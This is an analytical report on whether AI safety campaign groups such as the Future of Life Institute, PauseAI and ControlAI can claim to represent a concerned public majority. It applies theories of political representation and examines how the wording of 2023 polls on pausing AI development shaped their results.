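# Whether AI safety activists can claim to speak for a concerned majority

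## What it means to claim a silent majority

AI safety activists campaign for governments to slow, restrict or halt the development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, because they think such systems could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. The wider AI safety movement long worked behind the scenes, an approach that Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", but since 2023 several groups have campaigned publicly and cited polls in support. Surveys in the United States and Britain find that most people worry about AI and want slower development or stricter rules. Few people name AI unprompted as a leading problem, and fewer still march or write to their representatives about it. The activists nonetheless say that the public is on their side. If they are right, a silent majority supports them, and politicians who ignore them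 are disregarding what most voters want.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, called for a ban on "superintelligence", meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. It released a national US poll alongside the call. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, FLI's co-founder and executive director, on the result. Aguirre said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable."

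That remark and its setting involve three kinds of claim. An opinion claim is about what people think, for instance that most of them are worried. A policy claim is that most people want a particular law. A voice claim is that the speakers are the ones who carry the public's view to those in power. Aguirre's "they think it's unacceptable" is an opinion claim. It also works as a policy claim because it appeared in an announcement calling for a prohibition. "We did" leans towards a voice claim, since it presents the institute as having consulted humanity when the companies would not.

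A claim about public opinion needs a sound sample, a fairly worded question, and some reason to think that respondents weren't making up an answer on the spot. Even this kind of claim is easy to overstate. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles endorsed by FLI and dozens of other organizations, includes a poll in which a large majority agreed that superintelligence should wait for scientific consensus and public support. The declaration's website concludes that the public "is not persuaded" by the industry's claim that such systems are inevitable. But people who agreed with the poll's statement have not necessarily heard the industry's argument and rejected it.

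A policy claim needs more evidence, because people can dislike something and still reject a given remedy once they learn its drawbacks. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) makes a policy claim about a named bill. Before fully accepting it, a reader would want to know what respondents understood the bill to do and whether anyone had told them the case against it. The AI industry makes policy claims too. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) quotes Nathan Leamer of Build American AI on the "broad public demand" for a uniform national approach, which in practice means a federal policy that overrides state AI laws. Build American AI is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the industry, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation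 agenda* (2025). Both sides could claim the support of a voter who tells a pollster that Congress should do something about AI.

Polls about AI cannot establish a group's claim to speak for the public, because pollsters ask people what they think of AI, not whom they want to represent them. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came close to making such a claim when it launched an advertising campaign in February 2026. Its announcement described everyday Americans' perspective as "missing" from the election debate and promised to spotlight their stories, as Hardin (2026) reports in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*. Those Americans might be worried about AI, and might even want the law FLI wants, without wanting FLI to represent them.

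### The groups and what they ask for

Four organizations make most of the claims to speak for a concerned majority. FLI wants no superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. It also campaigns for ordinary safety regulation, with a budget of up to $8 million for the advertisements it launched in 2026.

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that began in 2023 and has an organized presence in more than 15 countries. It asks for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, secured in the end by a binding international treaty. Its own account of itself, da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, puts its spending over three years at under $600,000 and its largest protest at 300 people. (PauseAI US is a separate body with its own leadership.)

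ControlAI briefs lawmakers and seeks an international prohibition on superintelligence. Its *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* says the group campaigns only on extinction risk and leaves other AI harms to others.

The AI Policy Institute, an American research and advocacy group, regularly polls US voters and holds that AI policy "must reflect the will of the people". On its fundraising page, *Help us Advocate for Government Action on AI*, it describes its mission as reducing extreme risks from AI. The institute therefore already has a view about what the law should be when it measures public opinion, though that doesn't make its polls wrong.

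### The parts of a representative claim

None of these groups holds office, but the political theorist Michael Saward rejected the common view that only elected politicians represent the public. In *The Representative Claim* (2006), which he developed into a 2010 book with the same title, he argued that representation is less a fact that elections produce than a claim that somebody makes and others accept or reject. A representative claim is a statement to an audience that the speaker or someone else stands for a group and its wishes or interests. Members of parliament make such claims constantly, mostly without spelling them out. Saward expected unfamiliar claimants to be more explicit, and one of his examples is the anti-globalization demonstrators in Genoa who presented themselves to Western governments as representatives of the oppressed.

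He divided every claim into five parts. A maker offers an audience a subject that stands for an object. The object is a picture of a referent, which is the people or thing that actually exists. Aguirre's statement fits this scheme fairly well.

| Part | What it is | In Aguirre's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Whoever makes the claim | Aguirre and FLI |
| Subject | Whoever the maker puts forward as standing for others | FLI, the "we" that asked |
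| Object | The group as the maker portrays it | A humanity that finds the race to superintelligence unacceptable |
| Referent | The actual people behind the portrait | Everyone alive, of whom the pollsters questioned some Americans |
| Audience | Those to whom the maker offers the claim | Journalists, lawmakers and the public |

Most of the trouble comes from the difference between the object and the referent. For Saward, the object is always a portrayal of the electorate, never the electorate itself. Even when a poll measures the referent directly, the people who commission it choose the questions, and the maker of the claim chooses which answer to lead with. In the announcement that carried Aguirre's remark, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence. The poll had found 5% in favor of the current, unregulated path, so his 95% apparently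 includes everyone else, whatever they wanted.

The number of people a claim covers also matters. The Political Studies Association's *Good and Bad Representative Claims* quotes Greta Thunberg's claim to represent young people "who share my concerns" about the climate. Her claim is modest and hard to dispute because it excludes people who don't share those concerns. Aguirre's "humanity" includes everyone, even people who are eager for superintelligence or have never heard of it.

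Audiences can dispute a claim, which Saward called "reading back." His example is a constituent who retorts, "who are you to tell me what I want?" In the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the British people as deeply concerned about immigration, and in Saward's judgment the vote did not support that portrayal. Voters tested Howard's claim within weeks, but a claim that an advocacy group makes to legislators may never be tested, because the constituency, the people the group says it speaks for, may never hear it. Saward warned that claiming to speak for people could silence them, and that minorities with privileged access to the means of making claims could use such claims as a weapon. Those means include national polls and advertising campaigns, which cost money.

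Legislators have reasons to listen to activists who claim to speak for the public. *Reading Public Opinion* (Herbst 1998) studied how legislative staff, activists and journalists work out what the public thinks. It found that many of them dismiss the public's own views as uninformed and nebulous, and use interest groups and the media as proxies. So a busy legislative office may treat an activist group with a poll as representing public opinion on AI.

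Saward developed his account against Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), long the standard work. Pitkin examined two formal tests of a representative: authorization, meaning that people gave this person the right to speak for them, and accountability, meaning that they can question, correct or dismiss the person afterwards. The American public did not authorize FLI or PauseAI and cannot hold them to account, so their voice claims fail both tests. Pitkin thought these tests were too thin, and she defined representation substantively, as acting in people's interest and in a manner responsive to them. Saward points out in *Liminal representation* that this definition does not in principle require an election, so activists could meet it. Pitkin largely assumed that the public's interests exist before anyone speaks for them, whereas Saward thought that speakers help to create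 those interests by persuading people to see themselves as a group with something at stake.

Saward's account describes how a representative claim wins acceptance, but false claims can win acceptance too. This limit matters for poll-based claims. He offered the account as a tool of analysis, and in his view a representative claim is in principle neither good nor bad. Distinguishing legitimate claims from illegitimate ones requires further criteria.

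### Why a majority might keep quiet

"Silent majority" suggests people who hold a view but do not voice it. Political scientists call such a view latent opinion. The term is usually credited to V. O. Key's *Public Opinion and American Democracy* (1961), though Wiebe (1957) had already used it when he asked what gives public opinion its power over decisions that voters do not settle at the polls. John Zaller explains Key's latent opinions as ones that polls may not reveal but that are likely to emerge and matter later. In his example, President Kennedy believed in 1963 that voters would throw him out if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time showed no such depth of feeling, but Kennedy acted as if it were there, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right.

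The AI case differs in that pollsters can easily find opinions, but whether anyone would act on them has yet to be seen. That depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A voter can be sure that AI needs stricter rules and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. Miller and Peterson, in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, warn against lumping together the different things that make an attitude strong, such as its importance to the person who holds it and how readily it comes to mind. Ten polls in a row with the same majority would show that opinion is stable, but not that it is important to anyone.

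Low activity, though, is poor evidence of indifference. Mancur Olson gave the classic reason in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a law benefits everybody, it benefits those who did nothing to pass it, so each person does best to leave the work to others. Suppose a rule is worth $100 to each of 200 million adults, or $20 billion in all, and one person's evening of letter-writing raises its chances by one in a million. On average, that person gains a hundredth of a cent. If the rule were worth a million dollars to each person, the gain would still be only a dollar, so even people who think AI might kill them could rationally stay at home. But a company that stands to lose a billion dollars gains $10 million on average if its lobbying shifts the odds by one percentage point. Olson concluded that small groups with concentrated stakes organize easily, while large groups with diffuse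 interests mostly do not. Leading the Future, the industry's fund, started with more than $100 million, according to Newsio, while PauseAI had to make $600,000 last three years.

In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold explained why a diffuse majority has some power, even though Olson's argument seems to leave it with none. He distinguished attentive publics, who know that an issue is before Congress and have firm preferences about it, from inattentive publics, who have neither but could acquire both. Careful legislators worry about inattentive publics too, because an opponent or a campaign group may one day tell them what their representative did. The risk is greater when the harm is large, close to home and quick to follow, and when voters can trace it to a recorded vote. By this reasoning, a legislator who votes to strike down state AI laws takes a risk even if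 no constituent has ever mentioned AI, and a much larger risk than one who merely fails to propose a treaty on superintelligence.

Legislators have to guess at these future preferences. Brandon Rottinghaus tested Key's idea on American presidents and found that they anticipated public opinion more successfully when an issue was salient and an election was near. AI has not been salient for most voters, so politicians are likely to misjudge what the public would want, and a group that offers to tell them has few competitors and is unlikely to be proved wrong.

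### Silence as low priority

A simpler explanation for the silence is that other things matter more to people. Politicians tend to interpret it that way. In the comments under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founder of PauseAI's Australian branch recalls a first meeting with a politician's staffer, who said that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. The founder found this implausible, given polls in which four fifths of people were concerned, and only later concluded that people can be concerned without contacting their politicians. Da Rui and Fournes report that a member of the European Parliament agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support.

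Olson's argument only partly answers this reading. It explains why people who care about AI would not spend an evening writing letters, but not why few people name AI when a pollster asks an open-ended question about the country's most important problem. Answering takes little effort, and respondents can't leave it to someone else. Activists can fairly reply that the question allows only one or two answers, and that a voter who ranks AI sixth may still hold a candidate's bad vote on AI against them. But a concern ranked sixth is much less urgent than the emergency the activists describe.

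The activists' strategy papers are more cautious than their press releases. da Rui and Fournes write that politicians "face no political constituency that cares about existential risk", and that most of the general population is "oblivious" to catastrophic risk from AI. ControlAI likewise calls awareness the main bottleneck. People who are oblivious to a danger cannot already be a silent majority for a treaty against it. At most, a majority would support one after hearing the case. That forecast may be a good one, but the polls that record general unease about AI do not establish it.

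It is also unclear whether people are uneasy about the same thing. Another director of PauseAI Australia, commenting under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances, and adds that the group still keeps its message to politicians on extinction. A group may choose its own message, and members who dislike it can leave. But if the group then cited its membership as proof of public alarm about extinction, it would be substituting the activists' priorities for the ones people actually hold. And if half of those who care enough to join are more concerned about something else, the same is probably true of many who have only answered a poll.

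## Tests for people who speak for others without being elected

Suppose a campaign group tells a senator that the public fears extinction from AI, when most of the people it cites fear for their jobs. Political theorists disagree about what is wrong with this. The problem may be that the public never agreed to let the group speak for it, that the public has no way to answer back, or that the group has crowded out someone with a better right to be heard.

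In 2000 *The Economist* asked "Who elected Oxfam?", challenging the influence of an anti-poverty charity that nobody had voted for. A legislator who doesn't want to hear from PauseAI can ask the same question about it. Many theorists of representation think the lack of an election doesn't settle the matter, since an unelected activist such as Greta Thunberg may still represent people, and they have proposed other tests. They didn't design these tests for AI, and some fit it better than others.

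### Acceptance by the constituency

Saward (2016) argues in *Fragments of equality in representative politics* that a representative claim is democratically legitimate to the extent that the appropriate constituency, meaning the people it is about, accepts it and continues to accept it under open conditions. They must accept it intentionally and voluntarily, without threats or undue burdens. Conditions are open when people can make and challenge claims in many places and have reasonably equal access to the means of making them, when claimants respond to objections, and when no group is so marginal that it drops out of politics.

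Saward argues that democracy means rule by the people, so nobody else can settle who speaks for them. In *Making Representations*, he applies this to theorists like himself, who may study how citizens respond to a claim but may not rule on it from outside. Critics complain that this leaves no way to tell a legitimate claim from a preposterous one. Saward replies that they assume a vantage point above politics that nobody has. On his view, neither skeptics nor believers can judge whether PauseAI or ControlAI speaks for people merely by whether its forecasts seem silly or its warnings about extinction seem right. If a constituency accepts a claim made in support of a bad policy, the claim is still legitimate in Saward's sense.

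Legitimacy here is a matter of degree. Low acceptance among people who are free to respond is much stronger evidence about a claim's legitimacy than high acceptance among people who aren't. Saward makes an allowance for campaigners under repressive governments, such as the Nigerian writer Ken Saro-Wiwa, whose support nobody could measure. He would give such campaigners credit if they were trying to bring about open conditions. AI activists in Britain and the United States can't plead repression, so at most the spirit of this allowance applies to them. On that reading, a group that works to get people arguing about AI has a better case than one that only briefs lawmakers.

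Most people have probably never heard the claims that AI groups make about them. International charities face the same problem. Rubenstein (2014), in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation*, quotes Michael Edwards on the campaigners who protested against trade talks in Seattle. Edwards wrote that if the campaigners were wrong about trade, the harm would fall on farmers who had never heard of Christian Aid or Save the Children. It is unclear what it would mean for those farmers to have accepted the claims made about them.

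Silence doesn't show that people accept an activist's claim to speak for them, because nobody can intentionally accept a claim they haven't heard. An ordinary poll doesn't show it either, because it has no question about whom people want to speak for them.

A group might instead count only the people who have heard its claim. Suppose one adult in ten has heard a group claim to speak for the public on AI, and 70% of those approve. Then 7% of its constituency accept the claim, 3% reject it, and the other 90% have given no answer. Reporting this as 70% acceptance would be a mistake, particularly because people who notice an AI campaign are likely to be more interested in AI than people who don't.

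That leaves hypothetical acceptance, the forecast that people would accept the claim if they heard it. A pollster could test this by showing a random sample the group's actual statement and its opponents' reply, then asking respondents whether the group speaks for them. Asking after people had discussed the issue would be better still, and deliberative polls come close to this. Until someone runs such a poll, an unheard claim has neither passed nor failed Saward's test.

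When nobody disputes a claim to speak for others, it is easy to assume that everybody accepts it. Guasti and Geissel (2019), in *Saward's Concept of the Representative Claim Revisited*, find that even academic studies often fail to distinguish between the making of a claim and its reception. For example, a group might announce that it speaks for worried parents. A few newspapers repeat this, no parent writes in to object, and a year later the group is described in a committee briefing as "the voice of worried parents".

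### Authorization without a ballot

In *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), Laura Montanaro calls groups like Oxfam self-appointed representatives and argues that they can represent people democratically, though they don't always. She keeps the two formal tests, authorization and accountability, but argues that groups can pass them without elections. People give a group something like authorization when they join it, fund it, sign its petitions or attend its marches. They hold it to account when they quit, stop funding it, complain in public or back a rival.

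One reason to test unelected people's claims to speak for others, rather than leave representation to elected politicians, is that elections leave gaps, as Saward also argues. A voter gets one ballot for everything from taxes to schools and can't use it to show how strongly she feels about a single issue. New issues arise between elections, and some cross borders, where no elected politician has a mandate. Advanced AI is such an issue, since whatever a lab in California builds will affect people in Kenya, who can't vote in California.

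Nuske (2020), in *Who gets to judge*, builds on Montanaro's distinction between an affected constituency, whose interests are at stake, and an authorizing constituency, which backs the organization. For a charity like Oxfam these can be different people. Donors in rich countries pay for campaigns that affect poor people elsewhere, so the donors' approval isn't evidence that those people approve. Nuske thinks that both constituencies should judge an organization's claim to speak for others, and that researchers should measure the gap between them and ask whose portrayal of the represented group ends up in policy.

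With AI, the gap between the people affected and the people who authorize the activists is about as wide as it could be. If the activists are right about the danger, it affects everyone alive, whereas even a successful group is authorized only by some volunteers and funders. A volunteer movement does somewhat better than a think tank because its volunteers can leave, but voters whose poll answers appear in a press release have no similar way to withdraw.

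The most serious objection to relying on joining and quitting is that they reflect only the views of the organized minority, while the claims at issue are about everyone else. Low membership doesn't show that the public disapproves, either, because Olson's argument explains why people who favor a cause would still not join.

Even members may have less control over a group than it seems. Researchers once hoped that interest groups would work as small democracies, with members deciding what to lobby for. Nuske reports that later work found a growing gap between the priorities of group leaders and those of the people they speak for. The mismatch at PauseAI Australia between what recruits worry about and what the group tells politicians may be an ordinary example of this gap. A group could narrow it by letting members vote on its positions, or by asking them why they joined and publishing the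 answers. Doing so would give the group a good claim to speak for its members, though still not for the country.

### Representatives made by their audience

Montanaro and Saward mostly have in mind people who step forward to represent others, while the philosopher Wendy Salkin is interested in people who become representatives without seeking the role. *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (Salkin 2021) begins with Martin Luther King Jr. On December 8, 1955, the fourth day of the Montgomery bus boycott, King and other delegates met the city's leaders. The mayor asked who the spokesman was. Everyone looked at King, and the mayor told him to come forward and make his statement. King later wrote that he had neither started nor suggested the protest.

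Salkin calls what happened in that room audience uptake, which means that an audience takes one person to speak or act for others. She argues that when no formal procedure has selected a representative, uptake is enough to create one. The person doesn't have to want the role or even know about it. For example, a tourist briefly becomes an informal representative of her country when her hosts ask what her compatriots think of their president.

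Uptake gives a person influence because the audience forms beliefs about the group partly on the basis that this person is its voice. Salkin argues that this influence brings weighty duties to the people represented, although other considerations can override them. Both volunteers and conscripts have such duties, though what they owe may differ. She also distinguishes uptake from authorization. When a congressional office treats FLI as the voice of the public, it gives FLI influence, but the public has not authorized FLI to speak for it.

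If Salkin is right, an AI group can't excuse itself by saying that it merely published a poll and never claimed to represent anybody. Herbst found that legislative staff often use interest groups as a stand-in for public opinion, so a group that brings them a poll may well be treated as a representative. Suppose the poll asked about safety testing and a staffer concludes that voters want a treaty. On Salkin's view, the group still owes those voters something even though it never made that claim, and the least it could do is correct the staffer. Salkin also thinks that those who conscript a representative, here the staffer, have duties of their own.

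Rubenstein objects to defining representation by what the audience thinks, because that gives the audience all the power and the speaker no say over the standards she is held to. She was criticizing an earlier account by Andrew Rehfeld, but the objection applies here too. A hostile senator could introduce a PauseAI volunteer as the spokesman for everyone who worries about AI, then scold him for having nothing to say about deepfakes. Salkin can reply that duties grow with influence and that people conscripted as spokesmen may owe less than those who choose the role, which seems right. But an audience can pick the wrong spokesman, so its acceptance of him can show only that he has duties, not that his claim to speak for others is legitimate.

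Constituents have only weak remedies against an informal representative, whom they can't vote out as they could a member of Congress. They can protest, disavow the representative or dissent, but Salkin concedes that these remedies are less reliable. They also depend on people finding out that somebody has been speaking for them.

### Misuse of power, displacement and substitution

Rubenstein thinks theorists are wrong to focus on whether campaigners are good representatives. Most international aid groups deny that they represent anyone. In one survey she cites, fewer than a tenth said they spoke for the global South or for organizations based there. A group accused of representing people badly can therefore reply that it never tried to represent them, and the two sides end up arguing about what "represent" means. Even when groups clearly do represent people, she thinks they are often second-best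 at it and should sometimes step back in favor of somebody better, which we don't normally expect of a representative.

She argues that critics should instead ask whether campaigners misuse their power, since those who shape laws, directly or through public opinion, hold something like a share in government.

Her main example is an American law on "conflict minerals", Section 1502 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act. It requires companies to show that their minerals either did not come from the Democratic Republic of Congo or did not contribute to the conflict there. Two Western advocacy groups, ENOUGH and Global Witness, helped write it. Rubenstein says they also helped shape the list of speakers when regulators held a public discussion of the rules, although ENOUGH denied any part in that event. Congolese and American critics had warned that mining companies would leave, putting tens of thousands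 of miners out of work, and that the minerals trade did little to drive the war. Rubenstein thinks events proved the critics largely right. ENOUGH disagrees, and she accepts that later evidence could prove her wrong.

The most obvious misuse of power would be to damage the basic interests of vulnerable people, as this law may have done. But Rubenstein says the two groups did wrong even if the law worked, because they displaced Congolese organizations and scholars who could have contested their version of events. As a result, lawmakers missed out on those people's knowledge, and the Congolese organizations lost a chance to gain experience and contacts. She adds a subtler fault, which is keeping the ability to interfere in people's lives without any pressure to consider their interests, even if the group never interferes. One Congolese civil society leader said his side was not very happy with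 the two groups but was ready to work with them because they were so influential.

Rubenstein judges Oxfam more favorably. In 2011 it joined three Ghanaian organizations in publishing a report that attacked Ghana's health insurance scheme. The authorities had implied that the scheme covered 62% of the population, and the report put the figure as low as 18%. The insurance authority denounced the report but later changed its method of counting, which produced a much lower estimate. Outsiders kept calling it "the Oxfam report", so Oxfam may have unintentionally displaced its partners a little. But Ghana had a lively democracy in which officials and local groups could argue back, and this limited Oxfam's power more effectively than any internal complaints procedure would have. Rubenstein also distinguishes pressing elected officials to serve their constituents from representing those constituents.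 She thinks such pressure raises fewer questions when the officials have already promised voters what the campaigners want, as Ghana's government had, than when the idea comes from the campaigners.

AI activists are less likely to displace American and British voters, who, unlike the Congolese miners, elect the people being lobbied. They are more likely to displace others who want something done about AI. A committee can hear only a limited number of witnesses. If an AI safety group takes the place meant for "the public", a union, a parents' association or an artists' guild may not get a hearing, even though their members are also part of the public.

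One good objection to judging activists only by their power is that many of them have little. PauseAI is tiny compared with the industry's political fund, and it could argue that people should worry about the industry's misuse of power first. Rubenstein accepts that a group may sometimes be justified in misusing its own power a little to prevent much greater abuses by others. But she points out that ENOUGH and Global Witness could have made the same argument, and they helped to silence the people who were arguing that the law wouldn't stop the violence. This reasoning is especially risky for someone who expects human extinction, because almost any exaggeration seems small by comparison.

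The other objection is that a group can wrong people without having any power over them. A newsletter with forty readers can misrepresent what respondents told a pollster, and this wrongs the respondents even if no law changes and nobody loses a seat at a hearing. This report calls this substitution, which means presenting the activists' own priorities, reasons or remedies as those of the people they cite.

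Suppose a nurse tells a pollster that the government should regulate AI more strictly. She is thinking of chatbots that give her children bad advice, and she ranks the issue well below rent and health care. A group that counts her among the people alarmed about extinction replaces her reason with its own. If it says AI is among her most urgent concerns, it replaces her priorities, and if it says she supports a ban on superintelligence, it invents a policy position for her. These substitutions are hard to spot because each starts from a poll answer she really gave. The group can still argue that she *ought* to fear extinction, because that is persuasion and she is free to reject it.

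### When campaigners help to form opinion

The complaint about the nurse depends on her having had views of her own for the group to get wrong. Lisa Disch, a political scientist, thinks many scholars overrate how independent such views are. Disch (2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence", in which scholars expect representatives to respond to what citizens want, but find that what citizens want depends on context, including how politicians and campaigners present the issue. She faults this expectation rather than citizens' competence. In her view, representation is partly mobilization, which draws people together into a constituency and helps them form the preferences they then press on government.

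Lisa Disch said in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022), that people want both control over their representatives and creativity from them. Representatives under complete control are only delegates, while creative ones may do things for people that those people had not imagined.

If Disch is right, no one should demand that activists match existing opinion. Anyone who warned of a danger that few had considered would fail that test, however sound the warning. Many people may also have no settled opinion on superintelligence to match. Some of their answers to pollsters will be nonattitudes, meaning opinions made up on the spot.

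But this makes manipulation hard to rule out. New Books Network's *Lisa Jane Disch, "Making Constituencies"*, a summary of Disch's later book, lists manipulation among the worries her view raises, along with voter incompetence and false consciousness. Suppose an AI safety group runs a month of frightening advertisements, sees worry rise by ten points, commissions a poll and takes it to Congress as the will of the people. An industry lobby with more money could run a similar campaign to reduce worry. If no opinion is free of outside influence, checking what people thought beforehand can't settle whether either group found a constituency or manufactured one.

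Disch responds by judging the whole system on what she calls reflexivity. Representation is more democratic the more it draws out objections from the people represented, including objections they have not yet put into words. If rival campaigns, reporters and ordinary voters can challenge the advertisements with some effect, the resulting opinion has a fair claim to belong to the public. The same advertisements would be worrying in a country where nobody could reply. Saward adopted reflexivity as one of his open conditions.

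One weakness of the answer is that it's about systems, while people usually accuse a particular person or group of manipulation. A group could publish a slanted poll and cite the vigorous public debate around it as evidence that the system is healthy, which might be true even though the poll is slanted.

The philosopher Thomas Fossen thinks Disch gave up too much. In *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, he uses a trial to separate two meanings of "represent". A lawyer represents her client, which is a relation between two people. She also represents her client *as* an innocent bystander, which adds a third element, the portrayal. The portrayal may be entirely the lawyer's creation, but the client existed before it and can tell her it's wrong. Fossen concludes that a representative can help shape people's interests and still have a duty to respond to them.

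This seems a better basis for judging activists than requiring public opinion that no campaign has influenced. The nurse may have picked up her worry about chatbots from an advertisement last week, but the worry is now hers, and she can still say she never asked for a ban on superintelligence.

### Speaking only for oneself

An activist might try to avoid these difficulties by refusing to represent anyone. In *Unrepresentative Claims*, Hayat (2022) studied the leaders of France's Yellow Vests, who tried this. The movement began in November 2018 as a protest against fuel taxes and grew into a revolt against political elites. Its members distrusted anyone who offered to speak for them, including their own leaders. In the small town of Commercy, a group of them recorded an appeal that warned against appointing any representatives, because doing so would make everyone else passive. When Ingrid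 Levavasseur, a nursing assistant and an early figure in the movement, announced that she would run for the European Parliament, other Yellow Vests attacked her so fiercely that she withdrew. Two other lists did stand in the movement's name, but they won only 0.54% and 0.01% of the vote, a very clear rejection by Saward's test.

The leaders who lasted tended to be those who denied being leaders. Benjamin Cauchy, who was also a candidate for the European Parliament, said, "I do not represent anyone but myself." Hayat calls this an unrepresentative claim and argues that it gave the speaker a distinct kind of power. By refusing a mandate, a speaker showed that he was an ordinary member of the people, who could embody them in a way that an official spokesman can't. He could also choose how to present himself, and Hayat distinguishes speakers who appear as plain citizens from those who appear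 as members of a particular group or as singular individuals.

For AI activists, a sincere disclaimer that they speak only for themselves is attractive. An engineer can tell a committee that she has worked on these systems, that they frighten her, and why. She needs no poll, and no one can accuse her of inventing a majority. But Hayat's study suggests that listeners may still hear her as speaking for others. If she begins "as a mother", some will think she speaks for mothers. Rubenstein suspects that when an organization denies representing the poor, audiences can trust it more as a representative of the poor, because the denial sounds humble. And on Salkin's account, audiences can make a speaker their representative of a group whatever she says.

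People who don't testify would also lose out if every witness spoke only for himself, because the committee would hear only from those with the time, confidence and contacts to get there. A fair report of a good poll is sometimes the only way the views of millions of mildly worried people will be heard.

### Four questions for every case

One test is whether the constituency accepted the claim. Evidence of acceptance would be something people did knowing about the claim, such as voting, joining, or telling a pollster that the group speaks for them. Agreeing with a statement in a survey can support a claim about people's opinions or the policies they favor, but not a claim to speak for them. If most people have never heard the claim, no one knows whether they accept it, and the judgment has to rest more on the other tests.

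One test is whether the people a group claims to speak for can object and be heard. They need some chance of learning what the group says about them, and a way to dispute it that the group or its audience will notice. Elections are the strongest way, but reporters who read a poll's full questionnaire can help, and so can opponents who run their own polls. It's a good sign if a group has ever withdrawn or softened a claim because the people it cited protested. A private briefing for legislators does badly on this test even if it is accurate, because the people it describes may never learn what was said.

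One test is whether a group has substituted its own reasons and priorities for the public's. This means comparing the group's claims with the wording of the survey question, the worries respondents gave in their own words, and where they ranked AI against other issues. The group's proposed remedy should also be compared with what respondents supported. A group that reports broad support for regulation and then argues in its own name for a ban passes the test, but it fails if it presents the ban as what respondents asked for.

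One test is whether a weaker claim would have served. In the German cases that Guasti and Geissel examined, from city budgeting to parliamentary debates, people rarely said outright that they represented anyone. They more often said that the city needed more bike lanes, or that "seniors like me" needed park benches. AI activists can likewise say that a pause is necessary, that they and their members want one, that most respondents to a particular poll favored one, or that the public demands one and they speak for it. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before. If a lawmaker would have listened just as closely to a modest version, the group claimed to speak for other people unnecessarily. If only the strongest version would have moved the lawmaker, the group's influence depends on the part of the claim that is hardest to prove.

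## The 2023 pause letter and the first polls on extinction risk

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter eventually drew more than 33,700 signatures, according to Sentience Institute's *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat reducing AI's extinction risk as a "global priority", along with other large dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks.

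Both texts relied on the authority of their signatories, and neither claimed that the public agreed. But pollsters soon asked the public about the same ideas, which gave campaigners a majority to cite. In May 2023 Reuters and Ipsos found that 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity, while 22% disagreed. Daily Maverick (2023) quoted Landon Klein, FLI's director of US policy, who found it telling that "such a broad swath of Americans" worried about AI's negative effects. The poll supports that modest claim about public opinion. FLI needed different evidence to say that the public wanted a pause, and pollsters had begun to collect it in April.

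### Support for a pause

On April 3, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", then asked whether they would "support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". A pause was supported by 69%, including 41% who felt strongly. After feedback on social media and in the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens, randomly assigning each one of three wordings. A few days later, Rethink Priorities, an American think tank that regularly polls on AI, tried a more neutral version, described in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023).

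| Poll | What respondents read first | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 3 | Over 1,000 technology leaders want a pause, and why | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | The April 3 text | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, April 7–11 | The April 3 text and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, April 14 | "Some" technology leaders want a pause, and others disagree | 51% | 25% |

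YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. That is a fair reading, but only about 330 people saw each version, and two groups of that size can easily differ by seven points through chance alone. Its test could have missed a moderate effect. It is also odd that the April 3 text won 69% the first time and 61% a week later. The second poll covered citizens rather than all adults, put other questions first, and came after the news about the letter had faded, and any of these could account for the drop. Still, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one in all five versions. (Rival wordings mattered far more in 2024, when opposing groups polled Californians on a single AI bill.)

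The Rethink Priorities poll covered much more than the pause. The think tank funded it and recruited 2,523 adults through Prolific, an online pool of survey takers, paying each about 93 cents. Before they began, participants saw only the description "A survey about current attitudes", so people with a special interest in AI could not seek it out. Elsey and Moss kept the 2,444 who finished and passed two attention checks.

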